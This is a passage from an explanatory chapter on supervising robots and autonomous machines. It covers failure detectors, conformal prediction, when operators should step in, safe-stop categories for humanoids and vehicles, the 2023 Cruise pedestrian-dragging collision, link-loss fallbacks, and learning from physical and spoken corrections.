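2. Each example gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action. A high score means that the model rated the right action poorly.
3. For a target error rate of 10%, the designers take the 90th lowest of the 99 scores. Suppose it is 0.8.
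4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.2. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The kept actions are guaranteed to include the right one at least 90% of the time, no matter how inaccurate the model's probabilities are. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot does the right thing at least 90% of the time.

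This depends on new situations coming from the same mix as the examples, and in a cluttered place they probably won't. The guarantee is also an average, so a robot that is right 98% of the time in tidy rooms and 60% of the time in crowded ones still meets it if four rooms in five are tidy. The method also counts all errors equally, so fetching the wrong cup is as bad as putting a metal bowl in a microwave. If a failure is 1,000 times as bad as taking up a minute of someone's attention, a 10% error rate is far too high.

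### Failure detectors for learned robots

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Their output isn't limited to a short list of actions, so researchers have built detectors that monitor the robot as it works and raise an alarm when it seems likely to fail.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that combines two tests. The first uses two small neural networks to measure how unusual a scene is. One network has fixed random settings, and the designers train the other to copy its output on images from successful runs. The copy is accurate on familiar images and poor on strange ones, so a larger error indicates a more unusual scene. The second test generates a batch of possible next movements and measures how scattered they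 are. Movements that fall into two neat groups, such as left and right of a pillar, count as fairly certain, so the robot doesn't needlessly ask a supervisor which side to take.

ThriftyDAgger calls in the supervisor if either of its tests gives a warning, while this detector needs both. Requiring both reduces false alarms, because robots often cope with unfamiliar scenes, but the detector will miss a robot that is confidently doing the wrong thing. Römer and colleagues report that the detector was more accurate and gave earlier warnings than existing methods across five simulated and real environments.

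They also use conformal prediction, but for a different guarantee. They set each threshold from successful runs alone, so that only a chosen share of such runs would trigger a false alarm. This means nobody has to make a robot fail on purpose to collect data. But it doesn't limit how many real failures the detector misses, and a supervisor needs to know that number before she can safely look away.

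Suppose a robot does 200 jobs a day and fails 10. Its detector catches 8 of the failures and gives a false alarm on a tenth of the 190 successful jobs, so 19 of its 27 alarms are false. The chance of failure after an alarm is still about 30%, far above the 1.5% threshold for checking a job, so the supervisor should answer every alarm. Of the 173 jobs without an alarm, 2 fail, or about 1.2%, so she can leave those unchecked. If the detector catches only half of the failures, 5 of the 176 jobs without an alarm fail, or 2.8%, so she should check those too and the detector no longer saves her any work.

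Clutter can affect a detector in this way. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE, an earlier detector that estimates the risk of failure from the internal activity of the robot's model. They calibrated it on ordinary runs and then changed the conditions. On a real robot arm, the changes included clutter and new objects, tasks, lighting and starting positions. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. A perfect score is 1. π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA are the models that controlled the robots.

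| Detector | Simulated, π0 | Simulated, OpenVLA | Real arm, π0 | Real arm, π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every run | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

On the real arm, SAFE had an F1 score of 0.41, lower than that of an alarm that is always on. A permanent alarm can score well because F1 doesn't count successful runs in which a detector correctly stays off, and judging by the scores, well over half of the runs failed. Such an alarm would be useless to a supervisor, but 0.41 is still a poor score, and SAFE got it in the kind of setting where a supervisor would most want a detector.

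SAFECAST does better because its training and calibration data include deliberately disturbed runs, with extra objects in the scene or a reworded instruction. This is a sensible fix for anticipated disturbances, but a cluttered place will keep producing others.

An alarm also has to come early enough for the supervisor to act. A single score for the whole run would rate an alarm that sounds three seconds before a glass falls the same as one that sounds when the glass hits the floor. *FailureSpot* (2026) therefore evaluates detectors at every moment of a run and records how far into a failed run the alarm goes off. It sets alarm thresholds on familiar tasks and tests them on new ones.

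### When the alarm comes too late

*Diffusion-SAFE* (Fan and Kennedy, 2025) describes a hard case because the system had almost every advantage. It reverses the roles in the example of the corridor robot, so a person drives a car round a track and software takes over when it predicts trouble. The takeover doesn't depend on human reaction time, and the software has a complete map.

The software makes 15 predictions of what the driver will do over the next three seconds and runs each one through a simple model of the car. If more than half of the predicted paths leave the track or hit an obstacle, the software starts to take over. The car stayed in the safe area during 93% of handovers in simulation and 87% in tests with a small real race car. Both figures count only handovers that the software started, so a crash in which it never reacted would not lower them.

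The main cause of failure in simulation was late triggering. On sudden sharp bends, the predicted risk passed the threshold only after the software, which planned 1.5 seconds ahead, could no longer recover. The real car had further delays of about 0.36 seconds to compute each set of predictions and 0.1 to 0.2 seconds from the sensors and joystick.

The threshold of one half looks far too high under the inequality above, because even a 5% chance of a severe crash can justify stepping in. Fan and Kennedy report consistent performance for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, but that range excludes lower values, which might have helped. A lower threshold would also make the software take control from drivers who were doing fine. And 15 predictions can't measure a risk of 1.5%, since one prediction of a bad outcome counts as nearly 7%.

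### Who should switch modes

The rescue robot's software could also take or return control by itself. Chiou and colleagues tested this with their switchable robot in simulation and in a real building.

One system compares the robot's actual speed towards its goal with the speed expected if the map were clear of obstacles. It smooths the difference over time so that a brief pause doesn't count. In the first version, any large shortfall triggered a switch of control, which happened far too often in a pilot test. The final version makes an exception when the robot is reversing, because its driver is probably trying to get out of a tight spot.

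In both experiments, the researchers distracted the operators with extra work at some points and hindered the autonomous driving with sensor noise or an unexpected box at others. The table shows the average time to finish the driving task.

| Who could switch modes | Simulated robot, 16 people | Real robot, 12 people |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; joypad only | Not compared here | 366 seconds |
| The operator | 419 seconds | 328 seconds |
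| The operator or the software | 374 seconds | 350 seconds |
| The software | 392 seconds | Not tested |

Practice is a likely explanation for the 44 seconds saved in the simulation when software shared the decision to switch, so the result may not show that sharing is better. The same 16 people had done the operator-only runs seven months earlier, so they had more practice by the time they tried the other systems. When both could switch, the software started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches per run, and for four participants it started none. That seems too few to account for the time saved.

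The real-robot experiment varied the order of the systems, which mostly removes this problem, and the advantage disappeared. Operators who controlled the switching were clearly faster than with the joypad alone. When the software could switch too, the results were not reliably different from either. When some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, the software detected a lack of progress and switched to autonomous driving, and the operators switched back. The number of switches rose from about 9 per run to 15, and the runs in which the software switched most tended to be slower. The conflict may have slowed people down, or the software may have stepped in more often for people who were already struggling.

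The software could not distinguish an operator who had abandoned the robot from one who was using it for something else. A reasonable compromise is to let the software take control when the operator has given no command for some time or the link has failed, and otherwise only suggest a switch. Chiou and colleagues propose a similar scheme in which an operator in the middle of a manoeuvre could refuse a handover.

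### What experienced operators do differently

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) examines when people choose to step in. The 27 participants (11 novices, 11 with intermediate experience and 5 experienced operators) watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. Everyone saw the same prerecorded run in each tunnel. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The run then ended, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done next.

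Novices stepped in significantly earlier than more experienced participants, reacting to obvious signs such as the robot stopping near a wall. The more experienced participants gave the robot time to free itself and stepped in closer to the point where it was actually stuck. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because they had seen the robot sometimes solve a problem in that time.

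The robot explored more of the tunnels after help from intermediate or experienced operators than it did alone. Help from novices made no significant difference, and some of their interventions reduced the area it covered. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced operators (6.8) and well above intermediate operators (4.2), though only 19 people answered this question. Confidence is therefore a bad way to choose who should control the robot.

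In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble until late in the run, when it took a long passage it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. Most had presumably used their one intervention on something less important.

The study can't show that novices did badly because they acted too soon. They also placed worse waypoints, in one case sending the robot into the narrow tunnel where it would get stuck, so they might have done just as badly if they had waited. Participants could intervene only once, which gave them a reason to wait that they wouldn't have in real work. There were only five experienced operators, and the reported statistics suggest that the analysis treated each person's four runs as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

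Most participants said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. This would especially suit novices, who have trouble judging when it needs help. But the SAFE results show that a robot is also worse at judging this in clutter, so requests can't replace training.

### Acting early or letting the machine recover

The tunnel study seems to support waiting before stepping in, while the race car case seems to support stepping in quickly. Both can be right, because waiting is riskier with the car. A robot stuck against a tunnel wall will still be there in 20 seconds, but by then it will be too late to correct a car that has entered a bend too fast.

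The inequality compares helping now with never helping, but a supervisor can usually wait and look again. With the earlier numbers, her average loss from intervening is 15, made up of 5 for the interruption and 10 for the risk of doing harm. If waiting 20 seconds adds a loss of 2 for the delay, and a stuck robot frees itself in that period 70% of the time, her average loss from waiting is 2 + 0.3 × 15 = 6.5, so she should wait. If the same robot is at the top of a stairwell, waiting also adds a 1% chance of a fall, with a loss of 1,000. Even that small chance of irreversible harm raises the average loss from waiting to about 16.5, so she should intervene at once.

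Waiting is therefore the better default when the machine is merely slow, lost or stuck, and the supervisor has time to check again. If harm is possible, she can wait only while there is still time to notice the problem, decide what to do, send the command and have the machine stop. She won't know exactly when that time runs out, so she should act well before then. The case for waiting is also weaker than the experienced operators make it seem, because they had seen the robot recover before. Someone who doesn't know which situations this robot can get out of has no good way to estimate the 70%.

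She often has a less disruptive option, slowing the robot down. At 0.5 metres per second instead of 1.5, the robot in the example takes six seconds to reach the person instead of two. That gives her four more seconds to find out whether it needs help, and the robot can still solve the problem by itself. Slowing down is a poor choice for a machine that is blocking an ambulance or crossing a railway line, but in a corridor with something pale on the floor, it is probably the first thing to try.

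## Why stopping is not always safe

If the rescue robot walked on two legs, pressing the stop button could drop it onto whatever is lying in the corridor. "If in doubt, stop" is a good rule only for machines that do no harm once they are still, which excludes those that need power to stay upright or have stopped somewhere dangerous.

### Kinds of stop

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button. Sensors or software trigger a protective stop, for instance when someone interrupts a light curtain, a row of light beams across an entrance. Some machines resume on their own once the way is clear after a protective stop, but an emergency stop lasts until a person resets it.

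A machine can be stopped by cutting its power or by a controlled stop, in which it uses its own motors to slow down. A minimal risk condition is the state the machine should end up in, such as parked off the road, however it gets there.

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 divides stops into three categories by what happens to the power.

| Category | Power | Typical factory arm | Two-legged robot |
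|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off immediately | Brakes lock the joints | Falls |
| 1 | On until the machine is still, then off | Slows down, then brakes lock the joints | Stops, then falls unless something supports it |
| 2 | Stays on | Holds its position with its motors | Stands and keeps balancing |

The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, both of which end by cutting power to the motors. This makes sense for a factory arm, since a fault could restart motors that still have power. But a walking robot that lost power in mid-step would fall, even if brakes locked its joints.

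### Robots that need power to stand

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "fail-passive gap". The Siemens team built a work cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid moves small cubes between two stations. If someone breaks the light curtain or presses the emergency button, a safety controller sends the robot a wireless command to stop and stand. The robot then waits for a person to reset the system. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare this stop to category 1, but a stop that leaves the motors on while the robot stands seems closer to category 2.

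In the conventional system used for comparison, two switches cut the power, and the probability that this part fails dangerously is about 1.45 in a billion per hour. No such figure exists for the humanoid's balancing software, which has to work throughout the stop and for as long as the robot stands afterwards.

Stopping too abruptly can also knock the robot over, and a robot with one foot in the air has to put it down first. It takes 0.3 to 1 second to come to a standstill, which affects where the light curtain can go:

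minimum distance = walking speed × total stopping time + allowance for reaching through the beams

The standard sets a person's walking speed at 1.6 metres per second. With the paper's worst-case total time of 1.1 seconds, the curtain has to be nearly 1.8 metres from the robot, before the allowance is added. That total seems to assume a typical wireless delay. At the maximum delay of 0.192 seconds, the distance rises to about 2 metres, and the workspace measures only 3 metres by 1.5. The distance rises further if the robot is walking towards the curtain.

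Sometimes a humanoid robot can't stop upright. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller trained to bring a moving G1 to a standstill, along with two networks that assess whether it will succeed. One network estimates the probability of success from the results of earlier attempts. The other produces a danger score from the robot's height, tilt and speed in those attempts. The robot tries to stop upright only if several consecutive recent readings show a probability of at least 90% and a low enough danger score. Otherwise it enters a damping mode, in which its joints resist movement as it goes down.

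In simulation, the robot started from 179,650 poses taken from recordings of human movement, and the controller stopped it upright 96.4% of the time. The success rate was above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second and dropped at higher speeds. The two networks approved 3.89% of the attempts that would have ended in a fall, and 99.78% of the attempts they approved succeeded.

If these numbers all describe the same trials, the networks must also have rejected about a third of the stops that would have worked, causing roughly ten needless falls for every failed stop they caught. At that rate, using them is worthwhile only if a damped fall does less than about a tenth of the harm of a failed stop. The damping mode is basic, and Long and colleagues expect others to improve it.

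Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, argue that a humanoid should always be able to stop safely. That seems the better policy near people because they can always use the stop button, though the robot loses some speed.

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is developing a standard for balancing robots because its rules for driverless trucks exclude them and its rules for industrial robots don't cover the risks of moving around. The standard, ISO 25785-1, was listed as a working draft in June 2025. A year later it was a committee draft under consultation, still several stages from publication. The public summary of the standard, titled *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, describes robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", so the drafters evidently know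 that cutting power can be dangerous, but the summary doesn't specify how such robots should stop. The standard covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it wouldn't apply to a humanoid in someone's kitchen.

### Drones, surgical instruments and cars

Other machines have the same problem in different forms.

| Machine | If the power goes off | Safer fallback | What must still work |
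|---|---|---|---|
| Legged robot | It falls | Stand still, or go down in damping mode | Balancing software, joint motors, tilt sensors |
| Drone with rotors | It falls | Hover, then land on clear ground | Motors, battery, tilt control, a height reading |
| Surgical instrument in tissue | It may sag, or lock in place while the patient moves | Stop cutting and heating, hold still, then let the surgeon withdraw it | Support for the arm, a camera, a manual release |
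| Car in a live lane | It blocks the lane or rolls | Pull over if it has hit nothing and the path is clear; otherwise stop with hazard lights on | Brakes and, to pull over, steering and sensors on every side |

A drone that loses its motors 30 metres up hits the ground about 2.5 seconds later at nearly 90 kilometres per hour, ignoring air resistance. Hovering gives the supervisor time to think but drains the battery, so the drone has to start descending while it still has enough charge to land. Cutting the motors is right only if flying on would be worse, for example when the drone is drifting towards a helicopter and the ground below is empty.

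The safest response differs between a surgical instrument's functions. An instrument that is clamping a bleeding vessel should stop heating immediately but keep its grip. Automatic withdrawal is risky because tissue may be caught in the jaws, but holding rigidly is also risky if the patient coughs. The surgeon therefore needs a way to free the instrument by hand.

A car that stops abruptly endangers the people behind it. A California State Assembly paper cites a study in which 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported in the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. That figure doesn't show how many involved a sudden stop, but federal regulators investigated hard braking by Cruise's vehicles after several rear-end collisions.

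A car that can't continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition, preferably out of traffic. Cruise (2024), then General Motors' robotaxi company, told California regulators in filings that its cars' fallback depends on how much of the car still works. A car with a moderate fault pulls over. If part of its main driving system fails, it slows down gradually while steering out of places such as junctions, and if the whole system fails, it brakes quickly in its lane. So cars with more serious faults tend to stop in more dangerous places. California now requires manufacturers to describe how a driverless vehicle will make a controlled stop if it can't reach a minimal risk condition.

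*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that a "minimal risk condition", the stopped state an automated vehicle enters when it cannot continue its trip, need not be the least risky option. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise car severely injured a woman while moving to reach this state.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. While she was in the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour because its software predicted that she would leave the lane before it reached her. She did, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan, whose driver later fled, hit her at about 22 miles per hour and threw her into the path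 of the Cruise car.

Cruise's filing contains a legal review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical review by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The times below come from those reviews and from Koopman's reconstruction, and are given in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
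| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering, at 19.1 miles per hour |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 miles per hour |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds, caused by her body, triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour |

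One of the Cruise robotaxi's rear wheels was resting on the pedestrian's legs. She was severely injured but survived, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid the woman even if its software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Exponent's own calculations seem to contradict this. They show that the car could have avoided her by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed at that moment, too late for the car to detect her there and brake in time, but the Nissan had hit her two seconds earlier in view of the car's cameras.

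The car's first stop was the right response, but two mistakes then set it moving again. Just before impact, only the woman's raised leg was in view of the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. The software calculated that she was beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to move to the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map misplaced the lane's edge, so it drove on to find a better spot.

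A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. Better classification before the impact wouldn't have changed the car's response, because the software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. So Cruise had designed the car to drive on after some collisions that might have involved a person.

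The remote staff, contractors in Arizona, connected while the car was pulling over. According to an interviewer's notes, one saw the woman flung onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps". They probably had about four seconds before the car came to rest, and their video was slightly delayed. The software had not waited for their approval, so they saw the scene too late to prevent the dragging. The car's programming would have let it continue for up to 100 feet, but the wheel fault stopped it.

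The remote staff could have called the emergency services, but Koopman found no sign that they or anyone else at Cruise did, and a bystander made the call. About eight minutes after the collision, emergency crews used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the trapped woman.

Cruise did not point out the dragging in its first meetings with state and federal regulators, and California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October.

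### A separate rule for moving after contact

Pulling over is sensible for a car with a faulty sensor, but after a collision it could drag a person underneath the car. Suppose dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute while someone checks. The car should move without a check only if the chance that a person is under it is below 1 in 10,000. A car that has just hit something it can't locate has no good basis for putting the chance that low.

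Koopman argues that the car should not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone under it, and that a short wait for remote staff is worth the disruption. This is right, but remote staff may not be able to see under the car either. If they can't, the car should stay where it is until someone at the scene has looked, unless staying is likely to kill someone, such as on a railway crossing with a train coming.

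Koopman also suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to have its cars pull over so quickly. California now requires companies to report immobilised vehicles, which could add to that pressure. A stop after contact therefore shouldn't count against a company in the same way as a breakdown.

### When the link fails

A machine needs a watchdog to detect a failed link, because it can't rely on its supervisor to report the failure. The watchdog is a timer that restarts whenever a valid message arrives. If it runs out, the machine begins its fallback by itself. Ding and colleagues tested this on the humanoid by cutting its link three times in each of four ways, including switching off the wireless access point. The robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all twelve trials, but that is too few trials to rule out an occasional fall.

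A long timer lets a robot travel far without supervision. At 1.5 metres per second, it covers 30 centimetres in 0.2 seconds but 3 metres in two seconds. A very short timer, however, makes the robot stop at every brief loss of signal, and each stop carries a risk if the machine has legs or is in traffic. Messages should also include the time they were sent, because a link can seem to work even when it delivers pictures three seconds late.

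The fallback has to run entirely on the machine, using its own sensors and power. A collapsing ceiling can cut the signal and block the corridor at the same moment, and a network failure can disconnect a whole fleet at once. A robot that has lost contact cannot receive a retreat point, so the supervisor in the van should choose one before the robot enters the building and update it as the robot advances.

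In the companies' answers to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the usual plan for a car that loses contact is to pull over. This is a good default if the car has hit nothing, but a car that loses contact after a collision should stay still. It is safe to require a remote person's permission before a machine starts a risky movement, because the machine won't move without the link. However, a machine should never need the link to reach its fallback state.

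When the link returns, the machine should discard any commands delayed by the outage. "Drive forward" may have been a good instruction 30 seconds ago, before someone crawled into the corridor. A person should check the scene before the machine resumes.

### Stop, hold, retreat or continue

Designers should work through these steps for each place where the machine will operate, because it may have less than a second to choose.

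1. **Stop** if the machine's movement is the immediate danger. Use the quickest stop that leaves it stable, and cut the power only if it is safe without power or if every powered option is worse.
2. **Hold** if it may have touched a person, or if it can wait where it is without much risk. Keep the power on if the machine needs it to balance, hover or support a load. After possible contact, a person must check before it moves, unless staying put is likely to do greater harm.
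3. **Retreat** if waiting is dangerous and the way back is still clear. The machine has already travelled that route, but in a damaged building it has to check the route again.
4. **Continue** slowly to the nearest safer place if the way back is worse, provided that the machine can still steer and detect people in its path.

If none of these is possible, the machine should come down or stop wherever it will do the least harm. The supervisor also needs to know which of these her stop button triggers, so the label should describe the result, such as "stand still" or "cut power: robot will fall".

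## Correcting a machine while it works

A supervisor can correct many mistakes without stopping the machine or taking over its controls. Suppose the rescue robot is carrying a bottle of water to a survivor, with its arm so high that it brushes the cables hanging from the ceiling. The supervisor wants it to lower its arm and keep heading to the survivor.

A correction is an intervention that changes how a machine does a task while the machine keeps doing it. It is easy to confuse with other interventions that use the same buttons.

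| Act | What it changes | With the bottle of water |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | How the robot does the job | "Keep your arm lower" |
| Stop | Whether the robot moves | "Stand still" |
| Takeover | Who controls the motion | She moves the arm with the joypad |
| New goal | Which job the robot does | "Take the water to the other room" |
| Changed setting | The limits or priorities that apply to the robot's jobs | "Never raise your arm above one metre" |

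*HECTOR* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) describes a system for supervising a simulated fleet of up to 80 robots. The operator can add or cancel missions, change deadlines or priorities, and move robots between missions. These commands all set new goals or change settings, which suits someone in charge of 80 robots, but they give the operator no way to tell one robot that its arm is too high.

A two-second takeover can have the same effect as a correction if the robot then finishes the job. But during the takeover the supervisor has to keep the arm clear of the walls herself, whereas after a correction the robot's software still does that.

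### Four channels and three kinds of reach

People correct robots mainly by pushing them, moving a joystick, placing a waypoint or speaking.

| Channel | Good for | Bad for |
|---|---|---|
| Push | Showing direction and size immediately | Giving the reason; correcting from a distance |
| Joystick | Small movements from a distance | Arms with many joints; slow links |
| Waypoint | Choosing a place to pass through | Explaining what was wrong with the old route |
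| Speech | Naming objects, reasons and exceptions | Exact distances and fast movements |

Speech is quick but often ambiguous. *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (Grubert, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an operator who looks at an object and asks several robot arms to move "this" to the left bin. The software has to work out which object she means, which arm should move it and by what path. The paper proposes showing her the software's interpretation in a headset before anything moves. It is a position paper with no experiment, but the proposal is sensible wherever there is time for her to check the interpretation.

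It can also be unclear how long a correction should apply. After "keep your arm lower", the robot could lower its arm for this one movement, keep it low until it delivers the water, or carry everything low from now on. The supervisor probably means the second, because the cables are only in this corridor, but she didn't say so. A push or a nudge of the joystick is just as unclear.

Some systems fix the reach of a correction in advance. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) describes one with the shortest reach. The robot's model produces movements as a series of tokens, which are codes for small pieces of motion, and a person's command inserts other tokens into the series. In one test, the researchers told the robot to pick up a block without specifying which, then inserted movement towards one of the blocks for a second. In another,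 they steered the robot when it had misunderstood its instruction. The model stays the same, so a bad correction has no lasting effect on it, but the person has to repeat a good one every time.

### How a robot can learn from a push

Robot arms that work near people have usually treated a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common method, the arm behaves as if a spring connected it to its planned path. It gives way when someone pushes it and returns when they let go. A person who wants the arm to carry a cup lower has to hold the arm down for the whole trip.

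Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argue that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so a push is evidence of what they want. Their method works like this:

1. The robot rates each possible path on a few features, such as its length and its height above the table. Each feature has a weight, and the robot follows the path with the lowest total cost.
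2. When someone pushes the arm, the software bends the planned path smoothly through the new position, keeping the start and end fixed. It takes the bent path as an estimate of what the person wanted.
3. It compares the features of the two paths and changes the weights.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights, and the robot follows that for the rest of the job.

The rule for changing the weights is:

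new weights = old weights − step size × (features of corrected path − features of original path)

Say a push lowers the height feature of a cup's path from 8 to 5, and the step size is 0.1. The weight on height changes by −0.1 × (5 − 8) = +0.3. If it was 0.2 before, it is now 0.5, so height costs more and the robot carries the cup lower. (Bajcsy and colleagues print the rule with a plus sign because their weights measure reward instead of cost.)

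The rule comes from a model of how people push. The model assumes that a person is more likely to push the arm towards a path with a low cost by their own standards, but prefers not to push it far from its plan:

probability of a corrected path ∝ exp(−cost − λ × squared distance from the robot's plan)

Here λ represents how much the person dislikes the effort. The software searches for the weights that best explain all the pushes so far while staying fairly close to its starting weights. With approximations to make it fast enough, the calculation reduces to the simple rule above. A large step size means the designers have little confidence in the starting weights.

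The weight changes less as the robot improves. If the next push lowers the height feature only from 6 to 5, the weight rises by 0.1, and if nobody pushes, it stays the same. A distracted person's failure to push therefore doesn't count as approval, although the robot does carry on.

When a robot learns a weight from a correction, parts of its path that nobody has touched can also change. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that must pass two obstacles. Pushing it away from the nearer obstacle makes it keep its distance from the farther one as well. In a simulation, a robot that learned this way while carrying coffee over a laptop began to go round the laptop after four corrections, while a robot that only bent its path in the direction of each push needed more.

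Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a robot arm with seven joints. The arm tilted a cup as it carried it, held the cup too high or moved it over a laptop, and each person had to correct the arm. People pushed less hard and for less time than they did with impedance control, and the cup's path was closer to the right one. Their rating of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.7 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale.

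But participants didn't find the learning robot any more predictable (4.7, compared with 4.9 for impedance control). One said that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode". Although the robot did the job better, this is a serious weakness for oversight, because a supervisor needs to know what a robot will do after she lets go.

The test was also easier than real work because the researchers showed people the path to aim for, and the software already had a feature for whatever needed correcting. If someone pushes a cup away from a sleeping cat and the software has no feature for cats, it will attribute the push to height, tilt or whatever else it can measure.

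### When one push changes several things

It is hard to change only one aspect of a seven-joint arm's motion by pushing on it. Someone who presses down on the arm to lower the cup may also tip the cup. If the tilt feature rises from 1 to 3, the rule lowers the weight on tilt by 0.2, and the robot becomes more likely to spill the coffee.

Losey and colleagues address this by assuming that each push is meant to change one thing. The software finds the feature that changed most and updates only that feature's weight. Here height changed by 3 and tilt by 2, so the weight on tilt does not change. In a simulation with a clumsy person who kept pulling the cup towards themselves, this reduced the average number of moments at which they had to correct the robot from 5.24 to 3.56.

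With 12 real people, the results were less clear-cut. When the cup was both too high and at the wrong angle, updating one feature at a time left the robot with more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, this method protected the weight on tilt but did worse on height, which people were trying to fix. In both tasks, the robot made fewer changes in the wrong direction, and people reported having to undo less. But they pushed about as hard and for about as long as before, and the robot's actual paths were no better overall.

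A likely reason for the poor result on height is that the feature a push changes most isn't always the one the person meant to change. If the push had raised the tilt feature from 1 to 5, the software would have lowered the weight on tilt by 0.4 and left the weight on height unchanged. When there is time, the robot could ask "Lower, or more tilted?" instead of guessing.

### Spoken corrections in surgery

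With speech, a person can tell a machine what to change. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a surgical robot that takes instructions in ordinary language, and tested it on part of a gallbladder removal. Its software has two levels. A planner writes instructions based on the camera images, and a controller turns those instructions into movements.

According to the *SRT-H* project page (2025), the planner produces a task instruction, a corrective instruction such as "move the right gripper away from me", and a flag that determines which of the two the controller receives. Since the controller works from plain sentences, a person can replace the planner and speak to the controller directly. Periop Leader (2025), a trade publication, reports that the robot responded to spoken commands such as "move the left arm a bit to the left".

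To teach the robot to recover from mistakes, the researchers deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers, then demonstrated how to correct the error. *ImitateCholec*, the published dataset for this part of the operation, contains more than 18,000 demonstrations from 34 pig gallbladders, divided into 17 tasks.

The robot then completed the clipping and cutting on all eight gallbladders it had not seen before, without human intervention. ZME Science reports that it corrected itself six times per procedure on average. So the planner made all the corrections in these trials, and the perfect score doesn't measure how well the robot follows a surgeon's corrections. People may still have helped, since *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the work, describes the system as needing "only routine help from humans".

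Self-correction matters a great deal in a procedure this long. If each of the 17 tasks went right 98% of the time and the robot never recovered from a mistake, it would complete only about 71% of procedures. If it recovered from nine mistakes in ten, it would complete about 97%. (These rates are invented.)

Eight successes are still not many. A robot that failed in 30% of procedures would have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The organs were also dead, and Newser's *Pig-Organ Trial Suggests AI Robot Surgeons Are Coming* repeats the *Guardian*'s point that such tests leave out breathing, movement and flowing blood. The researchers did use red dye to imitate the look of blood.

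Another team has since tried a different learned system on live rabbits. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), a robot removed the appendix in three of four rabbits, using an electrical cutting tool. The software controlled the robot for 15 to 34 seconds each time. In the fourth rabbit, the robot's left arm was in an awkward position when the software was due to take over, and a safety limit on the joints ended the attempt before the software could act. The same could happen if a person correcting the robot leaves its arm in a position the software can't continue from.

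A better instruction helps only if the robot can carry it out. In *SutureBot* (2025), a person gave a stitching robot its instructions in place of its planner. The results were close to those with the planner, so the choice of instructions was probably not what limited the robot's performance.

Reliability can also vary a lot from one command to the next. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) tested spoken-style requests to a surgical camera on a model of the body, with ten attempts at each. The camera succeeded every time at focusing, giving an overview and stopping. It succeeded eight times out of ten at finding or following the tip of an instrument, but only five times at levelling the horizon. A surgeon can work with a camera like this if she knows which requests often fail. Otherwise she may waste half a minute on a failed attempt to level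 the picture.

### Learning from interventions

A robot that learns only by copying good demonstrations sees few examples of its own mistakes. A small slip puts it in an unfamiliar position, where its next movement is likely to be worse. DAgger, a method from 2011, deals with this by collecting the right actions for situations the robot gets itself into.

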